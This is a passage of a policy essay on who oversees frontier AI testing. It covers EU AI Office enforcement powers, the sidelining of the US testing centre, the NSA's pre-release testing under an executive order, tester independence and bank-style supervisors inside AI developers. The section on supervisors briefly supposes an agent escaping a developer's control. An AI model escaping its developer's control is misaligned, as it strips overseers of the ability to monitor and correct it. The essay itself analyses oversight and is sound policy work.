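- **Article 92:** if the documents aren't enough, or the scientific panel raises an alert, officials can evaluate the model. They can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code.
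- **Article 93:** officials can require a developer to comply with the law or reduce a risk. In an extreme case, they can make it restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, 3% would be more than €9 billion. Christoph puts the maximum at 1% for developers that withhold information or access, but Article 101 of the Act applies the 3% maximum to them too.

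Officials can also negotiate before they use Articles 92 and 93. If a developer offers to deal with a serious risk, the Commission can make the promise legally binding.

These powers are much stronger than anything CAISI or UK AISI has, but they may be slow. Christoph compares them with the EU's law on large online platforms. The Commission opened a case against X within months of that law taking effect, but took two years to fine it €120 million. A frontier model would probably be obsolete by then. Article 93 doesn't require officials to fine a company first, so they could act faster in an emergency if they had the evidence to defend the decision in court.

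Christoph suggests that the office start by sending requests to every developer that has signed the code of practice, so that answering becomes routine. Developers that haven't signed, such as Meta, can expect more requests and more detailed ones. The Commission doesn't have to announce its requests, so outsiders can't easily tell how often it has used the power since August. It could publish the number of requests each year without revealing anything confidential.

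Voluntary agreements have the advantage that engineers who trust a tester may mention a problem nobody thought to ask about, whereas a company that faces a fine will probably let its lawyers write the answers. OpenAI's weekly meetings with UK AISI would be hard to reproduce by legal order. The best arrangement is probably a voluntary one backed by legal powers that officials rarely need.

### CAISSI loses its directors and its reports

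CAISSI lost two directors between April and July 2026, when it was still called CAISI. The first, the AI researcher Collin Burns, lasted four days. The White House removed him after realising that he had worked for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. Anthropic was then in a dispute with the administration.

Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, replaced Burns and resigned three months later. According to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*, the Commerce Department confirmed his departure, but the administration gave no reason. Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, cited press reports that the White House had forced out both men, though this remains unconfirmed in Fall's case. NIST's director has since run the centre alongside his main job.

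The centre also became less open. In May, the Commerce Department removed a description of the three new testing agreements from its website without explanation, according to Transformer. In June, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told the centre to pause its public reports while the government carried out a new executive order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* notes that the Journal relied on unnamed sources.

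The pause was only partial, since the assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 came out in July. But Khanna, citing press reports, complained that the centre no longer published findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. Under the administration's own AI Action Plan, the centre was supposed to study this and publish evaluations "as appropriate".

Some public work continued through a private company. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that in October Scale AI published DualChem, a test to help agencies judge the risks of AI in chemistry. Meta, an AI developer, bought 49% of Scale in 2025. Somebody without a stake in the results should therefore check DualChem, though Meta's ownership doesn't make it a bad test.

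The criticism came from both parties. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, asked in June for the centre to be free to publish as far as possible, before the August date that the Associated Press gives for Congress's questions about the missing reports. He argued that open results help other researchers, and that the centre's work on DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe models. Khanna, a Democrat, wrote on 13 August to request the specific justification for each change by 1 September.

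Transformer reports that the centre seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the government forced the model's suspension. The evaluations seem to have had little influence on that decision, which came out of a struggle between presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. In July, the White House left the centre out of Gold Eagle, a new programme for coordinating reports of software flaws.

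In November, the Associated Press reported that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, citing two former officials who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The White House didn't answer specific questions about the centre. Critics fear that political appointees could change or suppress findings to please the industry, but the AP didn't report that anyone has done so.

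Others think that closeness to the president could bring the centre attention and perhaps more money, which it badly needs with a budget of $10 million. There is some support for this view in Britain, where UK AISI's chief technology officer advises the prime minister and its interim director in 2025 came from GCHQ, the electronic intelligence agency. The institute has kept publishing, and the system cards for GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable credit it with finding several weaknesses. They credit the American centre with none, although it may have shared some findings in confidence.

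So testers can work closely with a head of government and still publish their findings. But the White House reportedly drew CAISI closer after CAISI had stopped publishing reports, and there is no sign yet that CAISI has gained influence or money in return.

A bill in the House would write the centre's role into law, making it harder for an administration to sideline the centre. A duty to publish might also help, but the Pentagon's weapons-testing office shows that even a legal duty may not be enough. The law requires the office to put its annual reports online, but in 2026 it moved them behind a login that requires a Defense Department card (Army Times, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*, 2026). The defense secretary had already ordered cuts that removed about 74% of the office's staff and nearly 80% of its budget.

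### Executive Order 14409 and the NSA

The order behind the reported pause is Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. Its text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), tells agencies to set up a voluntary process for testing models before release:

1. The NSA and other agencies develop classified tests of hacking ability, and a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".
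2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on is covered.
3. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.
4. The developer and the government choose these partners together.

The 30-day period ends when the partners get the model, which may be well before its public release. It is also a maximum, so a developer could offer three days, while UK AISI needs more than a month for its full set of tests. The order covers only hacking, and it doesn't authorise compulsory licensing or approval of new models. The Congressional Research Service warns that the process could miss dangerous models if major developers decline to join, the threshold covers too few models or the review is too short.

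The NSA director makes "such a determination" after consulting other officials. The phrase could mean setting the threshold, deciding whether a particular model crosses it, or both. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reads it as both. On that reading, if the NSA sets a poor test, it would also use that test to clear models, and nobody outside the agency could catch the mistake.

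Outsiders know little about how the process works. The NSA's deputy director said in August that the agency wanted access to "all" AI models, but didn't say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). After a freedom-of-information lawsuit, the administration reached an agreement with the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project in September, but then declined to produce key documents about the process, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

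There are good security reasons to keep the tests secret. Developers could train their models on published questions. The NSA also knows how foreign governments break into networks, and a realistic test might reveal how it found out. The Pentagon made a related argument for hiding its weapons reports, saying that foreign adversaries could use AI to combine scattered details into a profile of American weaknesses.

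These arguments justify hiding the questions and some results, but not which developers take part, how many models the agency has reviewed or how a company can challenge a decision. A foreign spy would learn little from these facts, and Congress needs them to judge whether the process works.

The Federation of American Scientists proposes that the Pentagon bring in independent assessors with security clearances. It suggests federally funded research centres such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure facilities and experience in AI and cybersecurity. Their contracts restrict outside work, so the centres don't rely on money from the developers whose models they would assess. The Federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for "trusted partners", because early access to a powerful model is valuable and nobody outside the government knows how to qualify for it.

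I think the proposal would do more to protect the tests from developers than from the NSA. The Pentagon sponsors several of these centres, and the NSA is part of the Pentagon. Federal agencies would also keep the final decision, so they could ignore an assessor who disagreed. Assessors should at least be able to send their objections to the congressional intelligence committees, whose members can read classified material.

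A bill of 10 November from Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, would require developers to give the NSA covered models and details of their safety tests before release, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The agency would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, to check whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Developers would generally have to follow its recommendations before releasing the model, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. Gottheimer argues that outside testers lack the capacity and clearances to replace this review. That may be true today, but the bill would give the NSA more power, which strengthens the case for an outside check.

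### Who can dismiss the testers?

Private auditors and developers' own teams have masters too.

| Tester | Who can dismiss or disband it | Who can limit its access | Who can stop it publishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI | The administration | Developers | The administration |
| UK AISI | Ministers | Developers | Ministers |
| EU AI Office | The Commission | Developers, at the risk of a fine | The Commission |
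| Private auditor | The developer that hired it | The developer, within the contract and the law | The developer, unless the law requires a report |
| Developer's own team | The company's managers | The managers | The managers, apart from disclosures the law requires |

A private auditor is protected from a president who dislikes its findings but is still exposed to pressure from its client. In its 2025 report on GPT-5, METR disclosed that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the text before publication. METR deserves credit for disclosing this, because readers can't know what a less open evaluator has agreed to. Any evaluator's report should state who paid for it, who could edit it and what access the developer refused.

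Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has called for an independent, industry-led body modelled on FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers. Most brokers must belong to FINRA by law, so they can't dismiss it after a bad inspection. An AI version would need the same legal backing and a public regulator above it to stop members from writing themselves easy rules.

Developers' own teams usually have the best access and the least independence. In 2023, OpenAI promised 20% of its existing computing power to a new team to work on controlling future AI systems, but it disbanded the team less than a year later. California's whistleblower protections help employees who see a serious danger, but they don't stop a company from reassigning the people who look for such dangers.

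No tester in the table is fully independent, so it helps to have several that depend on different institutions. The White House can silence CAISSI, but it can't stop UK AISI from publishing findings on an American model, as UK AISI did for GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI could refuse to give UK AISI access to its next model, but it couldn't lawfully refuse the AI Office. A government that closed its own testing team and relied on one auditor would lose this protection.

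### Staff who change sides

Governments hire many of their best testers from the companies they test. Paul Christiano, the American centre's head of AI safety, used to lead alignment work at OpenAI. Such people know where to look for problems, but they may own shares in a former employer, have friends there or hope to return.

American ethics rules already limit some conflicts of interest. Federal employees generally can't work on matters that affect their own investments, and they often have to stay out of cases involving an employer they left within the past year. A testing institute could also require new staff to sell their shares in AI developers before they start and, for a year after they leave, bar them from joining any company they have tested. Longer bans would give more protection but would put off recruits who already accept a large pay cut.

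Burns's removal shows the opposite danger. If the Washington Post's account is right, he lost his job because he had worked for a company the White House disliked, not because of anything he did at the centre. Conflict-of-interest rules should apply equally to former employees of every developer. Otherwise an administration can use the rules to choose testers who suit the companies it favours.

The rules should also cover political appointees, because an evaluator who owns no shares can't do much about a superior with a financial interest in the result. The president's first AI advisers, David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, came from technology investment.

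### Permanent supervisors inside companies

Some researchers want governments to supervise AI developers continuously, as they do the largest banks. In 2014, the US Federal Reserve had teams of 15 to 20 people assigned to each of the eight largest bank holding companies. Bank supervisors like these read frequent reports, meet managers, question staff and demand more documents when something looks wrong. Some regulators place them in the bank's offices, while British supervisors mostly work from their own.

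Ongoing supervision would suit the oversight of AI developers because many of the dangers arise between releases, when a company trains a model or lets its own staff use it. An annual auditor might hear about an escaped agent ten months later. A supervisor who meets the monitoring team every week could hear about it within days, and would know the company well enough to notice if the team suddenly stopped reporting problems. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to host outside evaluators, but a company can dismiss those evaluators, which it can't do to a supervisor with legal powers.

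Supporters of the idea count three to six American companies at the frontier, fewer than Ball and Ramakrishnan do. Giving each company a team the size of the Federal Reserve's would take 45 to 120 people in total, and CAISI's budget would pay for roughly one team. Bank regulators usually charge banks for their supervision, and AI developers could easily afford to pay for theirs.

The main risk is that supervisors start to see things the company's way. They spend years with its staff, they may want to work there, and most of what they learn is confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether they have been too lenient. To counter this, bank regulators can move supervisors to another bank at least every five years, make them wait before taking a job in the industry, and have colleagues review their work. They can also examine the same problem at every bank at once, which makes a lenient team stand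 out.

Supervisors also have to act on what they find. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 open warnings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks. The Federal Reserve's own review found that the supervisors had identified serious problems but hadn't made the bank fix them quickly enough. A supervisor at an AI developer would need the power to suspend a training run, and superiors who would support that decision when the company complained to the White House.
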